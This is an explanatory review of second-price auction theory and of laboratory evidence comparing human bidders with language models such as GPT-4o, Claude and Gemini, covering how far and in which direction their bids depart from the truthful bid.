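# Do language models bid truthfully in second-price auctions? The experimental evidence

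## The second-price auction and how people bid in it, 1961 to 2022

A second-price auction is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists often call it a Vickrey auction after William Vickrey, who worked out its theory in 1961, though stamp sellers were using the rule as early as 1893, according to Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024). The theory is simplest for private values, where each bidder knows what the item is worth to her and nothing the others know would change it. Bidding truthfully, meaning bidding exactly that value, is then a dominant strategy, because it does at least as well as any other bid whatever her rivals do. A mechanism in which truthful reporting is dominant is called strategy-proof. Vickrey expected bidders to enjoy "a considerable saving in mental strain", but people in laboratory experiments have repeatedly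 failed to bid truthfully. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with these human results.

### Why the truthful bid is dominant

Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and the highest bid among her rivals is m. If she wins, she pays m and makes a profit of 30 − m. If she loses, she makes nothing. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays. She wants to win when m is below 30 and lose when m is above 30, and a bid of 30 achieves both.

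The proof compares a truthful bid of v, the bidder's value for the item, with some other bid b. Suppose first that the bidder overbids, so b is above v. If the highest rival bid, m, is below v, both bids win at the same price. If m is above b, both lose. The results differ only when m falls between v and b. In that case the truthful bid earns zero, while the overbid wins at a price above the item's value to the bidder. For example, a bidder who values the item at $30 but bids $35 loses $3 when the highest rival bid is $33.

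Now suppose the bidder underbids, so b is below v. Both bids win at the same price if m is below b, and both lose if m is above v. When m falls between b and v, the truthful bid wins at a profit and the underbid gets nothing. A bid of 27 against a best rival bid of 28 forgoes a profit of $2. If m equals v, winning and losing are both worth zero. Deviating from the truthful bid therefore never earns more. The argument does not depend on the number of rivals, how they choose their bids, or how the bidder feels about risk.

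None of this applies to the first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. A truthful bid can never earn a profit, so the bidder has to shade, or bid below her value, and the right amount of shading depends on what the others do. Suppose n bidders have independent values spread uniformly between zero and some maximum, and every rival bids the same fixed fraction of value. For a bidder with value v who bids b, the chance of beating all n − 1 rivals is proportional to b^(n − 1), so her expected profit is proportional to (v − b)b^(n − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, so the best bid is (n − 1)/n of value. If everyone bids this way, no bidder who cares only about expected profit can gain by changing her bid. A bidder with a value of 30 should bid 20 against two rivals and 24 against four. Bidders who are used to shading in first-price auctions make a mistake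 if they also shade in second-price auctions.

### How little an error costs

A dominant strategy can earn only slightly more than nearby bids. Suppose our bidder with a value of 30 faces two truthful rivals whose values are uniform from 0 to 49. The higher of the two rival bids is below m with probability (m/49)², so integrating her profit over the prices at which she wins gives an expected profit of (30b² − ⅔b³)/2,401 from a bid of b. A bid of 30 earns about $3.75 on average and a bid of 27 about $3.64, so underbidding by 10% loses roughly $0.10 per auction, or 3% of the expected profit. Overbidding by the same $3 loses about $0.12.

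The reason is that a small error rarely matters. The best rival bid lands between 27 and 30 in about 7% of auctions, and when it does, the bidder forgoes less than $3. The cost grows roughly with the square of the error, so a bid of 24 gives up about $0.39 on average, nearly four times as much as a bid of 27. A bidder who learns from her own results would need many auctions to notice a difference of ten cents per auction when her profits vary by ten or twenty dollars. An underbidder has even less to learn from than an overbidder, because her mistake never makes her lose money and she sees only that somebody else won the auction.

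### Sealed bids in the laboratory

In an ordinary auction, an observer cannot tell whether a bid is truthful, because the bidder's value is unknown. Experimenters solve this problem by assigning each participant a cash value for the prize, telling her what it is, and paying the winner her value minus the price.

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) used this method with business and economics students at the University of Houston, who bid in groups of five or ten for items with values drawn uniformly between $0 and $28.30. After every auction the students saw all the bids and the corresponding values. In the five-bidder second-price auctions, 67% of bids were above value, 27% were at value (within five cents) and 6% were below. With ten bidders the shares were 58%, 32.5% and 10%. The overbids looked like a fixed markup of about a dollar, although the estimate was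 sensitive to which data were included. Kagel and Levin point out that some earlier experiments, which had reported that bidders converged on truthful bids, had forbidden bids above value.

Few students learned to bid truthfully. Only 2 of 21 did so for five or more periods in a row at the end of a session, and there was no sign that anyone grasped the dominant strategy immediately after losing money. Kagel and Levin attribute this to weak feedback. With five bidders, winners lost money about 25% of the time, but a bidder's overall chance of losing money in a given auction was only about 5%. Most of the time, an overbidder either lost the auction or won at a price still below her value, which would have encouraged the idea that a higher bid improves the odds of winning at no cost.

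Two other explanations, spite and risk aversion, fit the data poorly. If bidders who drew low values had overbid out of spite, to push up the winner's price, overbidding would have varied with the value drawn, and it did not. Risk aversion does not explain the overbidding because the truthful bid is dominant whatever a bidder's attitude to risk. It could still explain bids in the first-price auction, where a risk-averse bidder shades her bid less to improve her chance of winning. In first-price auctions with five bidders, 92% of bids were below value, as theory predicts, but 78% were above the equilibrium bid of (n − 1)/n times value.

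The students did respond to the rules. Kagel and Levin also ran a third-price auction, a format invented for the laboratory in which the winner pays the third-highest bid and the equilibrium bid is above value. About 90% of bids in the five-bidder groups were above value. People moved their bids in the right direction when the payment rule changed, but in the second-price auction they did not stop exactly at their value.

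### The ascending clock

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step as bidders drop out, and the last one left wins at the price where the runner-up left. Choosing when to leave amounts to choosing a bid, so Vickrey treated this format as logically the same as the sealed second-price auction. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that people bid differently in the two. A high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely, but bidders knew their own values exactly, so truthful bidding was still the dominant strategy. Each group played one format 30 times. According to Li, the price equalled the second-highest value, as it would with truthful bidders, in 76% of the clock auctions and at most 20% of the sealed ones. Prices in the sealed auctions stayed too high to the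 end.

This comparison also counts against the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning, since they would presumably enjoy winning a clock auction just as much.

Li (2017) offered an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a bidder could first deviate from truthful play, the worst result of truthful play is at least as good as the best result of deviating. The sealed auction fails this test. A bidder with a value of $30 may lose with a truthful bid and earn zero, while a bid of $35 may win at a price of $12 and earn her $18. To see why bidding $35 is a mistake, she has to compare the two bids case by case and notice that a bid of $30 would also have won at $12. In the clock auction she doesn't need to make this comparison. At a price of $20, leaving earns zero for certain, and staying until $30 earns zero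 at worst. At $31, leaving earns zero, and staying risks a loss with no chance of a profit. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if a person who can't reason through such hypothetical cases could still recognise it as dominant.

The 1987 comparison had only two groups per format, so Li repeated it with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed auction and half played ten rounds on the clock. Values ran from $10 to $130, and the instructions gave no advice on how to bid. Li measured error as the distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be the price if everyone bid truthfully. The error averaged $8.04 under sealed bids and $3.19 on the clock in the first five rounds, and $4.99 and $1.77 in the last five. Both sealed-bid averages were larger than the profit of about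 $4 that a winner could expect if everyone bid truthfully. Errors were also smaller on the clock in a variant that no participant could have seen before, in which the winner had to beat the runner-up by a random extra amount. Familiarity with clock-style auctions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

This is not clear support for the theory, because the clock and sealed auctions differ in several ways at once, and only one of them, the chance to decide live as the price rises, makes the truthful strategy obvious in the formal sense. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), whose experiment Li lists among the replications, separated these features in Berlin, using the same value draws and translated instructions. In one format, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play the auction out, with each bid acting as an automatic exit price. In another,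 they bid live on a clock that hid how many rivals remained. After the first three rounds, showing the clock accounted for about half of the improvement over plain sealed bids, and live information about rivals dropping out accounted for almost 40%. Live bidding contributed the remaining 12% or so, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The theory fit the opening rounds better, where the live clocks produced clearly smaller errors than any sealed format. The clocks had no such advantage at the start of the unfamiliar variant, though participants had already played ten ordinary auctions by then. These results suggest that people find the truthful bid mostly by watching how auctions unfold, and that a rising price is a good way for them to learn it. What they learn carries over at least partly to other formats. Harstad's *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience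 with Pricing Rules* (2000) reports that overbidding persists after experience with second-price auctions, whereas experience with an ascending auction moves later sealed bids towards value.

### Do people simply overbid?

In the Berlin data, participants in every format began by bidding well below value. Systematic overbidding developed only under plain sealed bids, where eventually about 40% of bids were more than €1 too high. These results complicate the usual textbook summary that people overbid in second-price auctions.

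Rosato and Tymula (2024), in *A novel experimental test of truthful bidding in second-price auctions*, auctioned a real object. At the University of Sydney, 78 participants each bid once for a travel mug and once for a cash voucher worth up to 20 Australian dollars. The experimenters could not assign participants a value for the mug, so they inferred it from a separate series of choices between buying the mug at a fixed price and taking a sum of money. If someone's bid of $10 was her true value, she should be indifferent between buying the mug for $6 and taking $4 in cash. If she still prefers the mug when the cash offer is $5, she values it at more than her bid and has underbid.

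By this test, 50% underbid for the mug, by $2.21 on average, 37% overbid, by $2.34, and 13% were truthful. For the voucher, whose value is not in dispute, 35% underbid by an average of $2.69 and 25% overbid by $4.73. Underbidding was somewhat more common, but overbidders missed by more on average, though only slightly for the mug. The mug figures assume that the choices reveal the true value and the bids do not. Many participants also never switched between mug and money, so their errors could only be bounded.

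Other experiments also differ in whether people bid above or below value. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2023) had pairs of buyers bid over ten rounds, with a third participant as the seller collecting the revenue. Only 18% of second-price bids were exactly at value, and the rest were split almost evenly between bids above and below it. (Their first-price bidders, like those in Houston, shaded too little, bidding about 0.74 of value where the equilibrium was 0.5.) The table adds results from Cooper and Fang (2008) and Garratt and colleagues (2012), as collected by Rosato and Tymula.

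| Second-price experiment | Below value | At value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin, five bidders | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Kagel and Levin, ten bidders | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |
| Cooper and Fang | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| Garratt and colleagues | 41.3% | 21.2% | 37.5% |
| Dianat and Freer | 42% | 18% | 39% |
| Rosato and Tymula, voucher | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Rosato and Tymula, mug | 50% | 13% | 37% |

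Experience may explain part of the variation. The Sydney participants bid once in each auction, and first bids were low in Berlin too, while the Houston students played many rounds and saw every bid after each one. But experience cannot explain all of it, because even on a single day, the same person does not seem to consistently overbid or underbid. Of the 16 people in Sydney who overbid for the voucher and gave usable answers about the mug, 7 overbid for the mug and 7 underbid. The size of a person's error in one auction did not predict its size in the other.

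## The first experiments with language models as bidders, 2023 to 2025

The use of language models as auction bidders grew out of a broader proposal for experimental economics. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) suggested treating a language model, which is trained on vast amounts of human writing, as a simulated person. Horton called this person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who pursues given goals without error. A researcher describes a situation in a prompt, assigns the simulated person any money, information or preferences needed, and records what the model chooses.

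The argument is that people write constantly about what to buy, how to bargain and which prices are fair, so a model that learns from this writing, and from published social science, should pick up a good deal about how people behave. Horton tested the idea on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with three published experiments about fair prices, dividing money with another person, and the tendency to prefer whichever option is the status quo. The revision that Horton, Filippas and Manning released in February 2026 uses newer models and five experiments. Neither version includes an auction, so the paper offers a method for studying bidders but no evidence on how they bid.

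One of the five experiments adapted a survey in which about 82% of people thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and his co-authors gave GPT-4 six political outlooks and four price rises, and asked for 100 answers to each combination. The simulated respondents generally judged larger rises less fair, and conservatives and libertarians minded them less than socialists did.

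Another experiment, on pricing lotteries, is more relevant to auctions. People tend to misprice lotteries in a characteristic pattern, and they make similar errors even when the "lottery" is certain to pay its expected value, which suggests that they struggle with the arithmetic. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, made large errors of this kind. More capable models mostly gave the correct expected value, and they showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt described them as very bad at math. A capable model might therefore bid truthfully where a person would not, which would make it a worse stand-in for that person.

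Second-price auctions also raise the problem of memorization, which Horton and colleagues discuss at length. A model's training data probably contains many statements that a bidder should bid her value, and it may also contain reports that people overbid in experiments. A truthful bid could therefore come from working through the rules or from recalling the answer, and an overbid could be a mistake or an imitation of the human mistake. Horton and colleagues tested the shovel results by translating the prompt into ten languages and changing the product and the circumstances. Such checks can show that a result does not depend on one familiar wording, but they are less useful for an auction, because a model that recognizes the second-price rule can recall the dominant strategy in any language.

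### ChatGPT bids below value

An early test of the second-price auction found underbidding. Tsuchihashi (2023), in *How much do you bid?*, had ChatGPT bid in first-price and second-price auctions. Without an assigned persona, ChatGPT overbid in the first-price auction, as people do, and slightly underbid in the second-price auction. When asked to play an excellent economics student, it bid close to the theoretical prediction in the first-price auction but significantly below value in the second-price auction.

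A single change could explain why the persona improved ChatGPT's bids in the first-price auction but worsened them in the easier second-price auction. If the persona made ChatGPT shade its bids more, first-price bids that had been too high would move towards equilibrium, while second-price bids that had been slightly too low would move further from value. On this reading, the persona made the model try harder to protect a profit margin but no better at recognising when the payment rule already protects one. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. It does show that good first-price bids are poor evidence that a model understands auctions, since a model that shades its bids out of habit can also bid well in a first-price auction.

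Several other auction studies from these years provide less evidence about truthfulness because they tested other things. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen et al., 2023) introduced AucArena, in which models with limited budgets compete for a series of items in open ascending auctions. Because the budget is limited, a bidder with $50 left may be right to drop out at $30 on an item worth $40 to her, if she expects to buy something better with the money later. Dropping out below value is therefore not evidence of an error, and the experiment mainly tests planning.

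Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, used language models both to design experiments and to act as the subjects. In one scenario, an auction, closing prices came close to the predictions of auction theory. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The price in an ascending auction depends on when the runner-up drops out, so we can't tell from a price near the second-highest value how high the winner would have bid.

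InfoBid (2025) is closer in format, since it placed OpenAI's GPT-4o in second-price auctions. It studied how bidding changes with the information bidders receive, not whether a bidder with a fixed private value bids that value. Shah and colleagues group AucArena and InfoBid with Lu's *Claude, Gemini, and ChatGPT Walk into an Auction* (2025) as research on models as market participants in their own right. Shah and colleagues wanted to find out whether models could stand in for people, so they repeated the classic laboratory auctions.

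### Fifteen rounds of planning, bidding and reflection

Zhu, Horton and colleagues (2024) first presented the project in a workshop paper, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*. They ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 for less than $100 and reported that the simulated bidders shared many traits with human ones. A fuller paper, *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025), described how GPT-4-class models bid in several types of auction, including first-price, second-price, third-price and clock auctions.

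Three copies of the model, with names such as Andy, Betty and Charles, played 15 rounds together in the private-value auctions. Before the first round, each copy read the rules and wrote a plan of up to 100 words. It then learned its value and submitted a bid, with an instruction to follow the plan. After the round, every bidder saw all the bids and the winner's profit, and wrote a short reflection on what would have happened if it had bid higher or lower. It then revised its plan for the next round, in which it had a new value.

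An example of this loop comes from the first-price auction. Andy planned to start by bidding half of his value and then try bids between 30% and 70%. With a value of $73, he bid $36.50 and lost to a bid of $57. He reflected that winning at $57 would have earned him $16, and decided to try bids of around two-thirds of his value. Two-thirds is the equilibrium fraction for three bidders in a first-price auction, but Andy chose it in reaction to a single loss. The same reaction in a second-price auction would leave him a third below the truthful bid.

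The abstract emphasized that the models' bids were consistent with those of risk-averse people. That claim can only apply to auctions such as the first-price auction, because risk aversion cannot explain errors in second-price bids. The text noted that the models underbid in second-price auctions, a pattern the authors did not find in the human data. This contrast holds for the Houston students, who rarely underbid, but not for the Sydney participants, who often did. In the September 2026 revision, in which each bidder plays only once, about 81% of the GPT-4o bids that miss value by more than 2% are too low.

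### Why some of the models overbid

Some bidders in the 15-round auctions bid above value, and their written plans suggest they did so to be less predictable or to learn how their opponents played. One planned to mostly bid 65% of its value but add random bids "to disrupt predictability". The instructions had encouraged such experiments by telling bidders to maximize long-run profit and, to that end, to explore many strategies, "including possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes".

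Shah and colleagues therefore ran the auctions again with a single round. They removed every hint that the game might continue and told each bidder that its top priority was to maximize expected profit. Overbidding almost vanished, and second-price bids followed values closely. So the models in the longer game had largely been experimenting, as their instructions had told them to. Their overbids resembled the human error but probably did not come from the weak feedback that Kagel and Levin blamed for their students' overbidding. The single-round test removed both the later rounds and the encouragement to take risks in them, so it does not separate their effects.

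Overbidding also disappeared when the experimenters kept the repeated rounds but removed the planning and reflection. These bidders received only the rules and their value, and none of their second-price bids was above value. But they bid in much the same way in the first-price auction, which is a more basic failure than a few overbids tried as experiments, because the two payment rules call for different bids. Writing a plan seems to have helped the models respond to the payment rule, but also to have let them invent strategies that the second-price auction does not reward.

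### Changing the prompt

Horton and colleagues recommend showing results under many wordings, because a researcher can rewrite a prompt in minutes and report only the version that gives an attractive result. Shah and colleagues tried euros, rubles, yen and rupees in place of dollars and found the main features of the bids unchanged. They also translated the rules into Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Hindi. Bids were generally higher in the second-price auction than in the first-price auction, as they should be. The exception was Russian, where the model bid close to its full value even in the first-price auction, leaving itself almost no profit if it won.

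These checks support the comparison between auctions, but they provide less evidence about truthfulness, because second-price bids can be higher than first-price bids and still be well below value.

Other prompts were meant to improve the bidder's reasoning. One asked the bidder to think of a possible bid, consider how the others would bid, and work out what would happen if it then bid lower or higher. The prompt told it to go through every possible deviation and settle on the best strategy. The July 2025 abstract highlights this approach, called the language of Nash deviations, as one that can move bids dramatically towards the theoretical prediction.

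The prompt resembles the proof that truthful bidding is dominant, but it asks about "others" in general and leaves the model to think of the rival bids that matter. Suppose a bidder with a value of $30 expects the highest rival bid to be exactly $20. Bids of $25, $30 and $35 all win at a price of $20 and earn $10, so this expectation gives the bidder no reason to choose $30. The three bids give different results only if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $35.

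A more direct prompt told bidders that, according to economists, the dominant strategy was to bid their value, and asked them to consider whether the economists might be right. Another prompt used the same wording but falsely gave the dominant strategy as bidding 50% of value. This second prompt is a useful control because a model that bids its value after the first may have checked the advice or just followed it, and only a model that checks will reject the false advice.

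Against two truthful rivals with values spread uniformly from zero to some maximum, a bidder who followed the false advice to bid half her value would lose half her expected profit. Her expected profit is proportional to vb² − ⅔b³, where v is her value and b is her bid. This gives v³/3 for a truthful bid and v³/6 for a bid of half her value.

The study also included prompts that described the same rules differently, for instance by presenting the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would automatically leave a simulated clock auction. Later experiments, including *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), examine such descriptions in more detail.

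### An eBay-style marketplace

The same project tested bidders in a setting closer to a real market. On eBay, a buyer enters the maximum she is willing to pay, and the site bids for her, raising the price only as much as needed to keep her in the lead. This system, called proxy bidding, is much like a second-price auction because the winner pays roughly the runner-up's maximum plus a small increment. Many people on eBay wait until the last moments to bid, a habit known as sniping, even though it would seem simpler to enter their value once and leave it there. Sniping was much less common in early Amazon auctions, which extended the deadline whenever a late bid arrived.

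In the simulation, three bidders had private values between $0 and $99. Each auction was scheduled to last ten periods, which the prompt called days. In each period, a bidder could raise its maximum bid or leave it unchanged. One version always closed after the tenth day. In the other, a new maximum on the last day extended the auction by a day, with no limit of one extension. The experimenters recorded when the eventual winner last changed its maximum.

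According to revised figures from Shah and colleagues, 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed close were decided in the last scheduled period, compared with only 2 of 30 auctions with extensions (one more was decided during an extension). The median deciding period was the tenth with a fixed close and between the fifth and sixth with extensions. The models responded to the closing rule in the same direction as people on the two websites.

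Under both rules, most winners did not enter their final maximum at the start. If that final maximum was no higher than the item's value, their earlier maximums must have been below that value. The delay can still be sensible, because an early bid can raise the visible price and prompt a rival to raise its own maximum, which cannot happen in a sealed auction. This is particularly true if the rival has been bidding below its value.

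The July 2025 version also varied whether the seller had a hidden reserve price of $40, $50 or $60, below which the item would not sell. Together with the two closing rules, this made eight kinds of auction. The closing rule had a large effect on when the models bid, but revenue did not differ significantly between any two kinds of auction. The smallest p-value in the 28 comparisons was 0.886.

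## How far and in which direction models miss: the measurements of 2026

The early trials suggested that models underbid, but their prompts and numbers of rounds varied too much to show how large the errors were. In the September 2026 revision of their study, Shah and colleagues measured five models and human bidders on a single scale. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models from 2024 and early 2025 that answer more or less directly. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, so it writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. Llama-3-8B is a much smaller model that anyone can download.

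In the basic auction, three copies of the same model each bid once for a single item. The prompt gave each copy its own value for the item, a random amount between $0 and $49, and an instruction to treat maximizing its expected profit as its top priority. Each copy wrote a short plan and then a bid, without seeing the result of any other auction. The experiment produced 270 usable second-price bids from GPT-4o and about 90 from each of the other models.

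### How large the errors are

The scale is the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD:

SMAD = 100 × (average of |bid − theoretical bid|) ÷ (average theoretical bid)

In a second-price auction, the theoretical bid is the bidder's value, which averages $24.50 here. GPT-4o's SMAD was 8.7%, so its bids differed from value by about $2.13 on average. SMAD is based on the absolute size of each error, so overbids and underbids don't cancel out.

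| Second-price auction, private values | SMAD | Error at a mean value of $24.50 | Bids at value | Other bids: below / above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Houston, rebuilt) | 5.6% | $1.38 | 27% | 8% / 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | $0.05 | 99% | a single bid, below |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | $0.74 | 74% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | $2.13 | 31% | 81% / 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | $2.38 | 27% | 33% / 67% |
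| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | $13.45 | 4% | 94% / 6% |

For the models, "at value" means within 2% of it. For people it means within five cents, the margin Kagel and Levin used.

The human SMAD is an estimate, because published experiments rarely include the individual bids. Shah and colleagues instead simulated bids to match the shares of students that Kagel and Levin reported bidding above, at and below value. In the simulation, truthful bids scatter narrowly around value, overbids become rarer as they get larger, and underbids spread evenly down to a fixed limit. Shah and colleagues set the remaining parameters using other published figures, such as how closely bids tracked values. Redrawing the parameters 2,000 times gave a range of 4.5% to 6.8% for the human SMAD, and all five models fall outside it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that simple random noise cannot reproduce both the bid frequencies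 and the regression results from Houston, so the gap of three percentage points between people and GPT-4o is only approximate.

The gap between GPT-4o and Claude is also uncertain. In a second set of runs with the standard description of the rules, GPT-4o's SMAD was 11.8%, Claude's 8.1% and Gemini's 5.0%, which reverses the order of the first two. GPT-4o's SMAD rose to 14.8% at a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and to 12.9% at a higher one. Its average error could therefore be anywhere from about $2 to $3.60. Only the differences at the extremes are too large for such variation to explain. GPT-5-mini bids almost exactly its value, while Llama-3-8B misses by more than half of its value.

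### Which way the bids miss

Most of the models that err bid too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only one that mostly overbids, as the Houston students did.

Even Claude's overbidding depends on the setting. In another second-price auction, each bidder's value was the sum of a component common to all three bidders and a private one, as in the 1987 experiment by Levin, Kagel and Harstad. Bidding truthfully was still the dominant strategy, but when Claude's bid differed from its value, the bid was below the value 70% of the time.

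The same auction shows why SMAD alone can mislead. The human SMAD, reconstructed from Li's experiment, was 9.3%, and the three large non-reasoning models scored between 8.0% and 10.7%, all within the human range. But 80% of the human misses were overbids, while 92% of GPT-4o's were underbids. Someone using GPT-4o to forecast the seller's revenue would get the size of the typical bidding error about right but predict too low a price.

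### Which auctions are harder

Shah and colleagues argue that the models are more useful for ranking auction formats. People deviate most from theory in the first-price auction (24.8%), less in sealed second-price auctions, and least in the open ascending clock auction (3.5%), where bidders see their rivals drop out. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also deviate more in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction, and least in the clock auction wherever there are enough data.

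The study compares whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o agreed with people on eight of the ten pairs formed by five private-value formats, which gives a τ of 0.6. Both disagreements involved a closed clock that hides when rivals leave. One of them means little, because the human figures for the closed clock and the ordinary second-price auction differ by only 0.2 percentage points and come from different laboratories. Claude and Gemini each had enough data for four formats and agreed with people on five of the six pairs. GPT-5-mini's errors were too small to rank meaningfully, and Llama-3-8B's ranking of the three sealed formats was the exact reverse of the human one.

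The clock results are based on small samples. Only the losers of a clock auction reveal the price at which they would leave, and many runs produced no usable bids. Claude and Gemini each have 46 bids from one kind of clock and two from the other. GPT-5-mini has none, because it stated the dominant strategy instead of going through the price steps.

The first-price scores are also hard to compare, because the groups differ in size. The Houston figure comes from groups of five bidders, for whom the equilibrium bid is 80% of value, while the models bid in groups of three, for whom it is 67%. Bidding full value therefore scores 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. The human score of 24.8% corresponds to bids close to full value, while GPT-4o's similar score of 27.6% corresponds to bids of around 85% of value.

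Experience did not improve GPT-4o's bids. Over 15 rounds with full feedback, its second-price SMAD averaged 12.8% in the first five rounds and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Li's students cut their sealed-bid errors by more than a third over ten rounds. But an underbidder has few chances to learn from her mistakes in 15 rounds. If she bids 13% below value against two truthful rivals, she loses an auction she could have won at a profit only when the higher rival bid falls between her bid and her value. This happens in about 8% of auctions, or roughly once in 15 rounds. Shah and colleagues ran the 15-round test only with GPT-4o.

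### What the bidders planned

*Engineering Simplicity* examines the short plans that models wrote before bidding to find the source of their bidding errors. It covers 14,073 plans for sealed second-price auctions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model. Under the standard rules, Claude bid an average of $0.50 below its value, Gemini $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma $5.30. Claude's average is small partly because its overbids and underbids cancel. Its average absolute error was about $2.

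A program sorted the plans by their key phrases. The most common kind, bidding below value to keep a margin, would suit a first-price auction. Given a value of $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. In a second-price auction, a bid below value only adds a risk of losing. Keeping a margin was the main idea in 63% of Gemini's plans, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. Gemma's plans seldom mentioned a margin but often warned of overpaying, which also led it to bid too low. About 30% of Claude's plans were aggressive, aiming to improve its chances of winning, which fits its habit of overbidding. Kagel and Levin had suspected that their students overbid for the same reason.

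The best evidence for this explanation is that GPT-4o's plans and bids hardly changed between first-price, second-price and third-price payment rules. The table shows GPT-4o's bids as a fraction of value, pooled over many versions of the prompt.

| Payment rule | Theoretical bid with three bidders | GPT-4o's average bid | Plans that state an intent to shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% |
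| Second-price | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 0.88 | 60% |

The Houston students did better on this test, since they mostly raised their third-price bids above value. In a smaller set of auctions, Gemini's bids also stayed between 88% and 93% of value under all three rules.

A fixed habit of this kind could also produce one of the orderings that the models share with people. Suppose one of three bidders always offers 88% of value, whatever the payment rule. Her SMAD is 12% in the second-price auction and 32% in the first-price auction, so the first-price auction looks much harder for her even though she bids the same way in both. The same order holds for any fixed fraction between 80% and 100%, and it reverses below 80%. A bidder who always offers 45% of value has a SMAD of 55% in the second-price auction and about 33% in the first-price auction, close to Llama-3-8B's 55% and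 38%. The match with the human ranking is therefore weak evidence that the models find the first-price auction hard for the reasons people do.

The bids follow the plans closely. When a plan names an amount, the correlation between that amount and the actual bid is between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the model, and the average gap is between $0.28 and $0.82. When the plan is to shade, the bid is below value 97% of the time. Most of the error is therefore already in the plan, and the models rarely choose the right strategy and then bid the wrong amount.

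But plans that announced first-price shading led to bids only $1.84 below value on average, so shading does not account for the largest errors. The 4,541 plans that did not set the bid in relation to value at all led to bids $4.84 too low, and Gemma wrote more than half of them. In one such plan, Gemini chose half of its value as a good starting point.

The plans are also limited as evidence. A model writes its plan and its bid in the same answer, so a bid that repeats a number from the plan shows consistency, but the plan may not describe how the model arrived at that number. The labels are imprecise too. When another language model sorted a sample of the plans into the same broad categories, its labels matched the program's 64% of the time. Roughly 40% of the plans were exact copies of others that the same model had written for the same value and prompt. Removing the copies left 8,839 distinct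 plans and barely changed the results.

### Stronger models

An appendix to *Engineering Simplicity* tests GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard rules, their pooled average error was $0.03, compared with about $3.20 for the four older models.

Their plans also differ. A formal argument that the truthful bid is dominant was the main content of 55% of the plans by GPT-5, but of only 12% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 (43%) and GPT-5 mini (36%) fell in between, and no older model exceeded 1.2%. In many other plans, the stronger models simply asserted that truthful bidding was best. Gemini 2.5 Flash did neither in most of its plans, yet its average error under the standard rules was only $0.12, so a model evidently does not have to write out the proof to bid well.

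Models can also bid wrongly after writing out a proof. In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although the auction was second-price, and then bid $8.81 too low on average. Most of these plans came from a version of the prompt that described the second-price rule in unfamiliar words. Sonnet 5 seems to have matched the problem to a known solution rather than worked from the stated rules, though GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not make this mistake.

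*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found similar signs of recall outside auctions, in procedures that assign participants to places according to their stated preferences. In their intermediate text, the models named specific mechanisms and dominant strategies that the prompts had not mentioned. The preferences they reported were almost perfectly truthful in random serial dictatorship, where participants choose one at a time in random order. In other procedures, truthfulness depended on the model.

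Zhu, Shah and Parkes, who wrote *Engineering Simplicity*, also worked on the SMAD measurements, and the two studies use closely related prompts. Evidence from other groups is therefore useful, but there is little of it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a small test with two Meta models. Three bidders competed for one item under the VCG mechanism, which is identical to a second-price auction in the single-item case. The bidder with the highest value, $90, won all 30 auctions with each model. For this bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 every time, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between $75 and $100.

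This supports the finding that truthfulness depends on the model, but Llama 3.1 8B's errors were far smaller than Llama-3-8B's. Its winning bids averaged less than $1 below value, partly because overbids offset underbids. The experimenters reported truthfulness only for winning bids, and they had to rerun Llama 4 Scout after finding that their program had misread its answers.

### When the bidder does not know its value

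In all of these experiments, each bidder is told exactly what the item is worth to it. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy signal of that worth. Bidding that signal is not a dominant strategy, because the winner's signal is usually too high. A bidder who ignores this tends to pay more than the item is worth, a mistake known as the winner's curse.

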